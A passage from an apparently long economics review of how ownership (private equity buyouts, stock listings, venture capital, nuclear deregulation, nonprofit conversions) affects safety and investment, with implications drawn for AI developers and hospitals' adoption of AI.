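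The finding covers one trade in one state, where inspectors work from an established list of hazards. It applies poorly to AI tools that a chain uses for ordering or staff rotas, because inspectors don't check those tools in this way. The research design is still well suited to studying AI, because a fund can impose an AI system on the outlets it controls but not on the franchised ones, and a researcher could compare the two.

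Workplace injuries also fell, at least in some companies. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting decline in injury rates at the workplaces of listed American companies after a buyout. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the decline at between 11 and 15 per cent. The injury figures come from a government survey, and employees who feared for their jobs might have stopped reporting injuries. But federal safety inspectors also recorded fewer violations, which is harder to explain by underreporting. Job cuts fell mainly on workplaces with little injury risk, so the companies had not simply shut their dangerous sites.

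Companies whose injury rates fell further were more likely to return to the stock market afterwards. A fund may therefore profit from safety when it sells, as the theory suggests if buyers can see the improvement. Or well-run companies may both have fewer accidents and find it easier to list.

In an earlier draft of the paper, from 2018, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injuries did not decline at companies that were already private when the fund bought them. They tied the improvement at listed companies to relief from the stock market's pressure for short-term results. This fits well with Stein's model, in which managers cut useful spending that investors cannot see. Stein thought that a buyout's debt might make the pressure worse, and debt does seem to make workplaces more dangerous. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rise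 with borrowing and when cash runs short. In the buyouts of listed companies, something else must have outweighed the effect of the extra debt.

If these results carry over to AI, the effect of a buyout may depend on who owned the company before the fund did. A listed company that had been skimping on AI testing might do more of it after a buyout, whereas a founder's private firm might not change. The results rely on injury counts that employers have to keep, and nobody keeps a comparable count of the mistakes companies make with AI.

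### Nursing homes and hospitals

Most of the evidence of harm comes from health care. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity funds bought in 128 deals between 2004 and 2015. They compared these homes with other for-profit homes, so the results don't show how private equity ownership compares with nonprofit ownership. The data covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

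A difference-in-differences comparison showed a rise in mortality of 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 per cent, after private equity funds bought nursing homes. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the distance between patients and homes. Most patients go to a home near where they live, and living close to a fund's home should be unrelated to how ill someone is.

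To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60 per cent of the people who live near a fund's home go there, compared with 20 per cent of those who live further away. If 174 of every 1,000 people in the near group die and 167 of every 1,000 in the far group, the 7 extra deaths must come from the 400 extra people who went to the fund's home. That is 17.5 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients who go there.

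With the real data, this method gave an 11 per cent rise in mortality, or roughly 18 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The 2024 journal version reports the same percentage. The estimate's reliability depends on whether distance is unrelated to health. The researchers found no relation between distance and recorded illnesses, but patients may differ in unrecorded ways. The distance method also measures the effect on people who choose a home because it is close. A separate estimate for the average patient was similar, with small benefits for some. The five largest deals account for more than half of the homes, so a few owners heavily influence the result.

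The homes' staffing and finances help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who give most of the daily care, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient, though the homes took on more registered nurses. Interest payments more than tripled. Quality fell most at homes with larger debts and at those that depended more on Medicare. The best-known case is HCR ManorCare, a chain that the Carlyle Group bought in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to rent them. It could not keep up with the rent and interest and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

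In nursing homes, as in many uses of AI, the person at risk can hardly judge the service, and someone else pays for it. Homes bought by private equity firms also kept low-risk patients for longer and, as estimated by the distance method, billed Medicare about 8 per cent more per stay. Software that decides whom to admit, how long to keep them and what to bill could make the same changes faster.

Hospitals show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, compared 51 hospitals that funds had bought with 259 similar ones, for up to three years before and after the deal. They counted falls, infections and other conditions that patients acquire in hospital and that Medicare considers preventable. These rose by 25.4 per cent at the acquired hospitals relative to the others, or 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays.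 Infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein, rose by 38 per cent, although the acquired hospitals inserted 16 per cent fewer lines.

Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, which may explain the initial drop. Kannan and colleagues caution that funds do not choose hospitals at random, so the results do not prove that the buyouts caused the harm.

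In 2025 the same three researchers and two colleagues published a study of emergency departments. It compared 49 hospitals that funds had bought with 293 others, using Medicare records from 2009 to 2019. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, an article from Harvard Medical School, that deaths rose by 7 per 10,000 emergency visits from a base of 52, an increase of 13 per cent. Spending on salaries fell by 18 per cent in emergency departments and 16 per cent in intensive care, and the hospitals cut their full-time staff by 11.6 per cent overall. The researchers think the staff cuts probably caused the increase in deaths.

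Intensive care lost nearly as much of its salary budget as the emergency department, but deaths there did not differ significantly from those at other hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The acquired hospitals were also transferring more patients and shortening intensive care stays, so the figures may miss some of the harm. Intensive care may also have had more staff to spare. The funds made these cuts before hospitals had today's AI. A fund that expects software to take over some of the nurses' monitoring may cut further, and patients' outcomes will then depend on how well the software works.

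Other results from health care are neutral or favourable. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 21 million Medicare patients with five acute conditions. After a buyout, the 30-day death rate for heart attacks fell by 1.4 percentage points, with no significant change for the other four conditions. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the hospitals were admitting heart-attack patients who were less ill. In general practice, *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* reports 1.4 per cent fewer emergency visits after a buyout and no change in preventable admissions.

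The US Government Accountability Office could not find enough studies to judge how private equity ownership affects the quality of doctors' practices more generally, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians in *New Analyses Highlight Gaps and Emerging Risks of Health Care Consolidation*.

Studies of patients' outcomes can also miss people a hospital no longer serves. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity funds with 290 others, using data on more than a million births. At the acquired hospitals, the share of births under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12 per cent. An AI system that steered unprofitable patients away would raise the same problem, because the hospital's safety record could improve while the people it had turned away went uncounted.

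### Who sees the harm and who pays for it

Gupta and colleagues observed that the research favourable to buyouts came mainly from industries where customers can judge what they buy and the government pays little of the bill. This suggests that the findings are split because funds have stronger reasons than most owners to raise profits quickly, and so respond more strongly to whatever the payer rewards. A buyout should then improve safety where customers or insurers can see it and pay for it, and worsen it where the payer cannot see it or pays the same regardless.

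The table sets this prediction against the studies. The second column involves some judgement.

| Setting | Does the payer see the harm and charge for it? | Predicted change in safety | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Largely; diners can go elsewhere | Better | Better |
| Workplaces of formerly listed companies | Partly; a company's value falls as injuries rise | Better | Better |
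| Workplaces of companies already private | The same | Better | No fall in injuries |
| Nursing homes | Hardly; public insurers pay a fixed daily rate | Worse | Worse |
| Conditions acquired in hospital | Yes; Medicare counts them and reduces payments | Better | Worse |
| Emergency departments | Hardly; patients rarely get to compare hospitals | Worse | Worse |
| Intensive care | Hardly | Worse | No significant change in deaths |

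Hospital-acquired conditions are the most awkward case because they became more common after the buyouts despite a financial penalty. Medicare had listed these conditions and paid less to hospitals that did badly on them since 2009, before any of the buyouts in the study.

The owners could argue that the effect was too small to notice. Kannan and colleagues had about 13,000 stays per hospital, spread over three to six years. At 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays, a typical hospital would have had one or two more cases a year. Nobody could distinguish that increase from chance by looking at a single hospital, and the researchers found it only by pooling 51 of them. The financial penalty may also have been too small to deter staffing cuts. If cutting two nurses saves $200,000 a year and causes two extra infections, the cut loses money only if each infection costs the hospital more than $100,000.

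This defence makes the explanation more precise but also harder to disprove, because whenever a fund visibly lets safety decline, someone can say that the payer did not charge it enough. The explanation is testable only if its proponents estimate in advance how much an owner would lose from each accident and compare that with what the owner would save by letting safety decline.

In nursing homes, making quality visible without tying payment to it achieves little. The government has published star ratings for quality since 2009, but earlier studies found that patients hardly respond to them. Ratings fell after buyouts, apparently without costing the owners much. The effect of buyouts was also stronger at homes that relied more on Medicare, which fits this explanation, though those homes may differ in other ways.

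Some findings about nursing homes fit the explanation less well. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, and two studies in which fund-owned homes did as well as others or better during the Covid-19 pandemic. They also cite a study that found buyouts increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Competition may give families some power to reward better care, which would fit the explanation, but the payer and the daily rate were the same in both kinds of market.

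Differences in who can see the harm do not fully explain the injury results. Regulators and insurers could see injuries about as well at companies that were already private as at listed ones, yet only the listed companies became safer after buyouts. Private owners may already have been paying attention to injuries, leaving a fund little to improve. If so, the effect of a buyout depends on both who can see the harm and how well the previous owner responded to costs it could see.

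The explanation also came after most of the results were known, so those studies do little to confirm it. Better tests would examine what happens after a change in what payers see or reward. If Medicare began paying nursing homes according to how patients fared, homes owned by private equity should improve more than other for-profit homes. There would be strong evidence against the explanation if they improved no more than the others, or if quality kept falling after buyouts in industries where customers can easily judge quality and pay with their own money.

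The same reasoning gives different predictions for different uses of AI. A fund would have reason to fix a shop's customer-service chatbot that gives wrong answers, because annoyed customers can shop elsewhere. An AI tool that inflates bills brings in money until an insurer notices. If a tool missed one more case of blood poisoning in every thousand patients, it would be nearly impossible for any patient to detect, so a fund selling the hospital would have little to fear from it. An AI developer's model may harm people who are neither the developer's customers nor insured through it, and none of these buyout studies covers that situation.

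AI may leave better evidence than an understaffed ward, because software can record every recommendation it makes. A hospital chain that runs one tool at fifty sites would have enough cases to spot a rare error, but the chain's owner holds the records and would have to decide to examine them. Medicare would have claims from all fifty sites, and the researchers used such claims to find the extra infections. But a claim does not ordinarily record whether an AI tool was involved in the treatment.

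## Evidence from stock listings, venture funding, nuclear plants and hospital conversions

A stock-market listing is roughly the reverse of a buyout, because it replaces a few owners who know the company well with many who mostly see its published accounts. Stein's theory predicts that the managers of a listed company will cut useful spending that outsiders cannot observe. Economists have tested that prediction on thousands of firms, though not with AI in mind. They have also studied what happened when young firms took venture capital, when utilities sold nuclear reactors to profit-seeking companies, and when nonprofit hospitals became for-profit.

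### Investment by listed and private firms

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size, industry and prospects between 2001 and 2011. The private firms invested substantially more, and their investment was around four times more responsive to new opportunities. In an earlier version, *Comparing the Investment Behavior of Public and Private Firms* (2011), private firms invested nearly 10 per cent of their assets a year and listed firms 4 per cent.

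Listing makes it easier for a firm to raise money, but it also exposes managers to a share price. To separate these effects, Asker and colleagues studied firms that listed without raising new money, only so that existing owners could sell some shares. These firms became less responsive to opportunities after they listed, and soon behaved like other listed firms. Since they had gained no capital, exposure to the stock market is the most likely cause.

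The researchers also measured how strongly share prices in each industry react to earnings news, which is close to what α stands for in Stein's formula. In industries where prices did not react, managers had nothing to gain by making this year's profits look better, and listed and private firms were equally responsive. In industries where prices reacted more strongly, listed firms were less responsive, while private firms were as responsive as elsewhere. General laziness among managers of listed companies would not produce that pattern.

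Gilje and Taillard (2016) found the opposite in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, which examined 74,670 natural gas drilling projects in the United States. Gas producers are easy to compare because they sell the same product, use similar technology and face similar costs, so a rise in the gas price improves their prospects in the same way. Private firms' drilling responded 60 per cent less to the price than listed firms' drilling did. The gap appeared only when prices were high, which suggests that the listed firms were not simply drilling for the sake of growth.

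Shale discoveries provided a natural experiment for comparing listed and private firms. A shale well costs several million dollars, while an older type of well usually costs less than one million. After discoveries in 102 counties, listed firms increased their drilling there by 80.5 per cent, while private firms did not increase theirs. Private firms with shale land sold it to listed companies 63 per cent of the time and to other private firms 5 per cent. Twelve private producers listed after the discoveries, and all but one said they did so partly to raise capital to drill shale.

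The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Gas producers' share prices react less than most to earnings news, so their managers have less reason to cut investment, and restricting the larger database to gas producers reproduces Gilje and Taillard's result. Listing therefore seems to help when a project needs more money than private owners can raise, and to hurt when investors judge managers on each quarter's profit. Most of the data on private firms also come from family firms, which are very different from a private AI developer with billions of dollars from outside investors. According to a Federal Reserve survey that Asker and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of larger private firms had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder ran 83 per cent of them. Only about 4,000 of some 6 million private American firms had venture funding in 2007.

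Tax records support the same conclusion as the gas wells. Laura Kawano, Elena Patel and Nirupama Rao, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), report that listed firms put 11 percentage points more of their investment into research and development than comparable private firms did. Listed firms made 30 per cent of the sales in the sample and did 60 per cent of the research. After listing, the average firm raised the research share of its investment by 17 points, while firms that left the stock market cut theirs dramatically. The economists caution that a firm may list to pay for research it already planned, in which case listing did not cause the increase.

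This study contradicts Asker and colleagues more directly than the gas study does because, like theirs, it covers the broad American economy. The results may differ partly because the two papers count different things as investment. Most research spending goes on wages, which American accounting rules generally treat as a running cost. It therefore doesn't add to a firm's recorded assets, but it does appear on its tax return.

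The tax result also fits poorly with Stein's theory, since he expected managers to cut spending such as wages. This may be because listed companies publish their total research spending, so investors can see it and may reward it. But companies don't have to publish how much of it went on safety testing, so a cut there could still go unnoticed.

More recent evidence shows that stock-market pressure can also slow firms down. *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* (Song, 2025) analysed about 356,000 American wells drilled between 2010 and 2023. Listed and private firms responded alike to the oil price until it collapsed in 2014 and 2015. From 2016, listed firms drilled 1.5 per cent more for each $1 rise in the price, while private firms drilled 2.9 per cent more. Private firms backed by private equity also responded more than listed firms, so lack of money does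 not explain the difference.

Investors had changed their minds about growth. Money invested in oil and gas producers at the start of 2010 grew by 19 per cent over the next ten years, while the same sum in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, roughly tripled. Shareholders and analysts began to demand "capital discipline", meaning less drilling and more cash for shareholders. Song used a language model to classify 15,000 analysts' reports and found that analysts had become less favourable to higher spending. He also suggests that large firms held back to avoid bidding up the price of drilling rigs and crews.

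For AI, the drilling studies are mainly relevant to speed. Building the largest models takes far more capital than most private owners could supply, so a listing should speed up a developer's work while shareholders want growth. If shareholders lost patience with the cost of data centres, as oil investors did with wells, listed developers might slow down while private rivals kept buying scarce chips and electricity. Slower spending would not necessarily mean more caution, because a developer told to save money could cut its safety tests before its data centres. None of these studies measured harm to other people, so they are weak evidence about risk tolerance.

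Many AI developers have little or no profit, so investors may instead judge them on revenue growth or on how their latest model compares with a rival's. Managers could then look better on these measures by releasing a model early, which is a different distortion from the one that Asker and colleagues detected.

### Research after a listing

The quality of a firm's research can change even if its spending on research doesn't. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) measured quality by counting how often later patents cited a firm's patents, compared with other patents from the same year and technology. A much-cited patent has usually led to something new.

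Bernstein's 2011 draft compared 1,488 firms that filed to list and did so with 323 that filed and then withdrew, between 1985 and 2003. Comparing firms before and after listing would mislead, because firms tend to list just after a breakthrough and would probably have become less exceptional even without listing. The firms that withdrew may have been weaker to begin with, since investors may have turned them away. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ, an American stock index with many technology companies, during the two months after each filing. A fall in the market leads some firms to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research.

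He explains the method with three types of firm. "Sure things" list whatever the market does, "long shots" always withdraw, and "sensitive" firms list only if the market holds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are equally many firms of each type, that their research would score 12, 4 and 8 if they stayed private, that listing lowers any score by 2, and that markets rise half the time. The firms that list then average 8.7 and those that withdraw average 5.3, so listing appears to improve research. But all the firms that filed in rising markets average 6.7, and all those that filed in falling markets average 7.3. The market determined whether a firm listed for only a third of the firms, so dividing the gap of 0.67 by one third gives the correct loss of 2 per affected firm.

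Bernstein found that listing reduced citations per patent by about 40 per cent over five years, while the number of patents stayed the same. Important inventors left, and those who stayed produced less original work. The firms partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies. After five years, purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios and were of higher quality than those developed in-house.

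The main threat to the method is that a falling market might itself damage research. Bernstein checked this by looking at market movements after firms had decided whether to list, and these had no effect on later research. The estimate still applies only to firms whose plans depended on the market. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), almost a third of the abandoned listings dated from 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. Bernstein also warned, in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012), that the results do not show that listing is bad for innovation overall, because the prospect of listing may encourage people to found innovative firms.

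For an AI developer, the finding suggests a shift towards research that investors can readily understand. Improvements to a current product are easier for them to understand than work on how to control systems that do not exist yet, so a listed developer might do less of that work even if its total research spending did not fall. Departing researchers could also add competitors. Newly listed firms in Bernstein's sample were more likely to produce spin-off companies, and in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, more competing teams can mean more danger.

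Founder control may soften these effects. In the 2011 draft, when the chief executive also chaired the board, novelty fell less and inventors were less likely to leave. Bernstein took this as a sign that these executives had less to fear from the market. Anthropic's founders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes, have more protection than such executives. But protection from the market lets a founder pursue a daring product as easily as a safety programme, and patent citations don't show which of the two a founder pursued.

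### Venture capital and time to market

Venture capital is the form of ownership most clearly associated with speed. In *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, Hellmann and Puri (2000) used hand-collected data on more than 170 young technology firms in Silicon Valley to compare innovators, which were creating a new market or technology, with imitators, which were entering an existing one. Innovators were more likely to obtain venture capital. Firms with venture capital took significantly less time to bring a product to market, and the difference was greatest among innovators.

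CTech's *How is VC financing affecting your startup's go-to-market strategy?* describes how the researchers interviewed people at the firms and reconstructed each firm's history as a timeline. The timelines rule out the most basic mistake, crediting a fund with a product that was already on sale when it invested, but they cannot fully separate investors' influence from their choice of start-ups. If funds prefer start-ups whose prototypes are six months ahead, those start-ups will reach the market about six months sooner even if the investors provide only money.

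The stronger result among innovators is weak evidence that venture investors speed up the firms they fund. Investors can help an innovator develop its product, find its first customers and hire specialists, while an imitator can copy an existing product and may need little help to launch quickly. But the result could equally mean that funds are better at spotting innovators that are nearly ready to launch. Venture funds also appear to back riskier and more novel start-ups when money is plentiful, as it has been in AI, so the firms funded in a boom may differ from those in Hellmann and Puri's sample.

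A firm can launch sooner without taking less care. Suppose a start-up needs 18 months to build a product and 6 months to test it. Venture money could pay for more engineers and shorten the building to 12 months, with the testing unchanged. Or the investors could press the firm to skip the testing. Either way the product launches six months sooner, so a study of launch dates could not distinguish the two cases. The evidence therefore supports the theory's prediction that venture-backed firms move fast, but leaves open whether they spend less on safety or accept more risk.

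The first product also mattered more to those firms than to an AI developer, which releases a new model every few months. A venture-backed developer with an established model may be under less pressure to launch than one that has sold nothing yet. Faulty software that a young firm sells to a few dozen businesses mostly harms those customers and the firm's investors, but a faulty language model can reach millions of people within days of release.

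### Nuclear reactors under the profit motive

Nuclear power is closer to what worries people about AI, a company seeking profit while operating something that could cause a disaster. Beginning in the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities there sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers (Davis and Wolfram, 2012, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). State regulators had set the utilities' prices largely to cover their costs, whereas the new owners earned the market price for their electricity. Some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

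Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared several measures of safety before and after the sales, at reactors that changed hands and at those that stayed under price regulation. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity. Researchers in this field count unplanned outages, among other events. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, explain that most of these outages start with a sudden emergency stop of the reactor, which puts extreme stress on the equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident.

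In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market want to avoid incidents because they can lead to costly shutdowns. As a hypothetical example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at $40 each. Suppose that $3 million a year of extra maintenance would prevent five days of unplanned shutdown. An independent owner would save $4.8 million, so it has good reason to do the maintenance. A utility that can recover three-quarters of its losses from its customers would save only $1.2 million, so it has less reason to do so.

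The same owner may neglect precautions against a rarer and larger accident. Suppose an inspection would close the reactor for five days and cut the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the inspection is worth $10 million to society and costs $4.8 million. If the owner could lose at most $2 billion, including the plant, the inspection is worth only $200,000 to the owner, who would skip it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of American reactor owners. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, argues that this limit is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, came to set the safety standards. The standards make owners carry out inspections that would otherwise be unprofitable for them.

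Later work weakened the finding that safety improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller effect of the sales after correcting what they considered problems with the method and data. With 2008 and 2009 excluded, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hausman replied in the same journal that year. The increase in electricity output looks firmer, since *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) found that it held up with additional years of data. Even on the critics' figures, the sales did not make safety worse, so the available measures give little support to the fear that prompted the research.

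Those measures cover frequent, minor events. If a severe accident happens once in 10,000 years of operating a reactor, then 50 reactors running for ten years have about a 5 per cent chance of producing one. Doubling the danger would raise the chance to just under 10 per cent. Either way, the most likely outcome is no severe accident in ten years, so comparing owners could not detect the change. Fewer emergency stops are encouraging because serious accidents can begin with one, but they do not directly measure the risk of a severe accident, which matters most.

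The new owners may also have run the plants better for reasons unrelated to the profit motive. Davis and Wolfram report that the sales left three companies with a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company that runs many reactors can apply what it learns at one to all the others. If the utilities had sold their reactors one by one to inexperienced buyers equally driven by profit, the results might have been worse.

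Researchers found no widespread safety lapses after the deregulation of US airlines, US railways and British nuclear power, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. Airline and railway safety improved in the long run. All three industries lost economic regulation but kept safety regulation.

The nuclear case is reassuring about speed in one respect, because owners got more output from the reactors without a measurable loss of safety. It also implies that an owner will pay for safety when failure interrupts the income. This applies to some uses of AI. For example, if software that runs a warehouse fails, deliveries stop, so the warehouse's owner has good reason to test it beforehand. But an AI model that gives dangerous advice or helps a criminal usually keeps working, and its developer keeps charging for it. The developer would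 then lack this incentive to pay for safety, unless customers left or a court or regulator intervened.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also make a defect at one owner's plant expensive for other owners. Jack Devanney, a critic of the commission, writes in *A 50 million dollar hairline crack* that it routinely shuts down all similar plants after finding a defect in one, and he cites a case that could affect 23 plants. He considers this wasteful, but it gives every owner a reason to care how the others maintain their reactors. American AI developers have no such regulator, and a flaw in one company's model may even bring its rivals more customers.

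### Hospitals and nursing homes that became for-profit

Glaeser and Shleifer argued that nonprofits are more careful because nobody can pocket the savings from cutting quality. If so, quality should fall when a nonprofit becomes for-profit. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha tested this on American hospitals in a 2014 *JAMA* paper. They matched 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds*, they compared the two years before each conversion with the two years after, leaving out the conversion year.

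The hospitals' total margin, which is profit as a share of revenue, rose by 2.2 percentage points after conversion, compared with 0.4 points in the comparison group. The researchers found no difference in death rates, quality of care or the proportion of poor and minority patients. Jha told the *Harvard Gazette* (2014) that the question of for-profit status is "a distraction" for anyone who wants to improve hospital care.

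The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that most earlier data came from the 1990s and generally linked conversion to higher margins but also to higher mortality. The later study included more than 1.8 million patients at the converting hospitals alone, but these hospitals were unusual. They were more often small or medium-sized and in the South, and less often teaching hospitals, according to Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014). Two years may also be too short for the effects of postponed maintenance or the loss of senior staff, for example, to show up in death rates.

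The result may mean that for-profit hospitals are as careful as nonprofits, or that the nonprofits already behaved like businesses, so conversion had little left to change. Evidence that not-for-profit hospitals respond to financial incentives much as for-profit ones do favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the hospital result is not evidence that conversion would be harmless for an AI developer whose nonprofit board has been restraining it.

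Kannan and colleagues found that preventable complications rose by a quarter at hospitals bought by private equity funds, whereas Joynt and colleagues found no decline in quality after hospitals converted from nonprofit to for-profit. The studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that borrowed money and an early resale may do more damage than the mere right to distribute profits. If so, the main question about an AI developer that gives up nonprofit status is who its new investors are and when they want their money back.

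*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, a review of the research, reports that some measures of quality fell after nursing homes in the United States and Sweden became for-profit. Homes that went from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved, but the improvement began before they converted. If a home's quality score climbs steadily from 60 to 70 in the three years before a conversion and from 70 to 80 in the three years after, its average rises from 65 to 75. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the ten-point gain to the conversion, even though the score was already rising at the same rate. Quality may likewise have been falling already in the homes that became for-profit.

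Comparisons of hospitals at a single point in time have the same weakness, but they show how for-profit hospitals run today. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71 per cent of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported that staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 per cent at nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that slightly fewer heart-attack patients died in hospital at for-profits, 6.26 per cent against 6.53 per cent, but more had unplanned readmissions within 30 days. Staffing matters for AI because hospitals often rely on a nurse or doctor to check the software's recommendations. An understaffed hospital can keep this check as official policy when its nurses have no time to do it, and so tolerate more AI errors without anyone having decided to.

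The hospital study gives no reason to expect a converted hospital to test its AI tools less, though the extra profit could pay for more of them. The study is a weaker guide to AI developers than to adopters such as hospitals. A hospital that becomes for-profit still treats much the same patients under the same licensing rules, and Medicare still pays much of the bill. A developer that gives up nonprofit status usually does so to raise money for larger models, so its legal form, budget and speed all change together. Comparing the years before and after could not separate the effect of the legal form on speed from the effect of the budget.

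## Surveys and spending records of AI adoption by owner

Hospitals offer the best comparison of how different owners use AI. Private equity funds, other for-profit companies, nonprofits and governments all own American hospitals that do much the same work, and the American Hospital Association sends them all the same survey. For firms in general, the evidence is mostly payment records and surveys by consultancies that sell advice on AI.

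### Hospitals owned by private equity

Friebel and colleagues matched the association's main 2024 survey to a database of hospital buyouts, which let them separate hospitals under private equity from other for-profits. Of 4,305 general hospitals, 2,290 answered at least one question about AI. Among these, 22 of the 70 hospitals under private equity had fully integrated AI into some area of work, compared with 9 of the 105 other for-profits and 718 of the 2,115 nonprofits (including government hospitals).

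The researchers then adjusted for each hospital's size, admissions, teaching status, accreditation, rural location and local competition, and for differences between states. They estimated that if all the hospitals had the same kind of owner but kept their other traits, 33.3 per cent would have adopted AI under private equity, 8.8 per cent under other for-profit owners and 32.4 per cent under nonprofits. The raw figures were 31.4, 8.6 and 34.0 per cent, so the traits in the model explain almost none of the gap between other for-profit hospitals and the rest.

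The private equity figure is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 19.8 to 46.9 per cent. A simple calculation from the raw figure for the 70 hospitals gives about 21 to 42 per cent. But those hospitals belonged to only 23 chains. If head office decides about AI for the whole chain, the data contain closer to 23 decisions than 70, and the same calculation gives about 12 to 50 per cent. When Friebel and colleagues allowed for chains and regional differences, private equity's lead over other for-profit owners was 19.6 percentage points, with an interval from −2.8 to 42.1, so the data are consistent with no lead or with one of about 42 points.

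Non-response is a bigger problem because response rates differed so much between owners. The table shows how far the true figures could be from the reported ones, depending on whether the hospitals that did not respond had adopted AI.

| Owner | Hospitals | Answered | Adopted AI | Adoption if no silent hospital had adopted | Adoption if every silent hospital had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private equity | 224 | 70 | 22 | 10% | 79% |
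| Other for-profit | 417 | 105 | 9 | 2% | 77% |
| Nonprofit and government | 3,664 | 2,115 | 718 | 20% | 62% |

Hospitals that don't use AI may be less likely to fill in a survey section on it, though probably not every hospital that left the section blank was a non-adopter. When Friebel and colleagues counted them all as non-adopters, private equity hospitals fell behind nonprofits.

In another check, they removed hospitals that had once belonged to a fund from the "other for-profit" group. Funds have bought 555 hospitals in the database since 2000 and have since sold many of them. Without the former fund hospitals, private equity's lead dropped from 24.5 points to 9.4, which is too small to distinguish from chance. That would happen if, for example, 65 of the 105 other for-profit hospitals had once belonged to a fund and none of the 65 had adopted AI, because the nine adopters would then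 come from only 40 hospitals. This pattern would appear if funds had sold hospitals without modern software, or if one large chain that had once gone through a buyout happened to be slow with AI.

The similarity between private equity and nonprofits is also less certain than it looks. They differed by 0.9 points, but the interval runs from private equity being about 11 points behind to 13 ahead. Government hospitals probably also lower the nonprofit figure, since they use much less AI than private nonprofits.

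Private equity's lead over other for-profits came entirely from clinical AI, such as tools for diagnosis or for predicting which patients will deteriorate. Adjusted adoption of clinical AI was 34.5 per cent under private equity and 7 per cent at other for-profits. For operational AI, which covers billing, supplies and staffing, adoption was just under 4 per cent in both groups and 7.4 per cent at nonprofits. Friebel and colleagues suggest that private equity funds invest in clinical services that bring in revenue, and cite earlier evidence that hospitals bought by funds selectively added robotic surgery and digital mammography.

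AI costs a hospital an estimated $2.5 million to $5 million up front and takes an estimated 18 to 24 months to pay for itself. A fund that planned to sell the hospital after five years could recover that money if it adopted AI in the first year or two. If it waited until year four, the buyer would collect much of the gain, and the fund would profit only if the buyer paid extra for the software.

In the same survey, 49.7 per cent of private equity hospitals, 57.6 per cent of other for-profits and 71.1 per cent of nonprofits reported regulation and safety as a challenge to using AI, after adjustment. Private equity funds may worry less about safety, or nonprofits may have gone further with AI and met more of the difficulties. Friebel and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, but the low response from for-profit hospitals makes either hard to establish.

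### Chains, records software and the for-profit gap

The association's separate technology survey shows far more AI in for-profit hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69 per cent of for-profit hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. This survey counts any predictive model that displays its results in the electronic patient record, including older statistical formulas. Friebel and colleagues required full integration, so a chain halfway through installing a tool in all its hospitals would count as a user in the technology survey and a non-adopter in the other.

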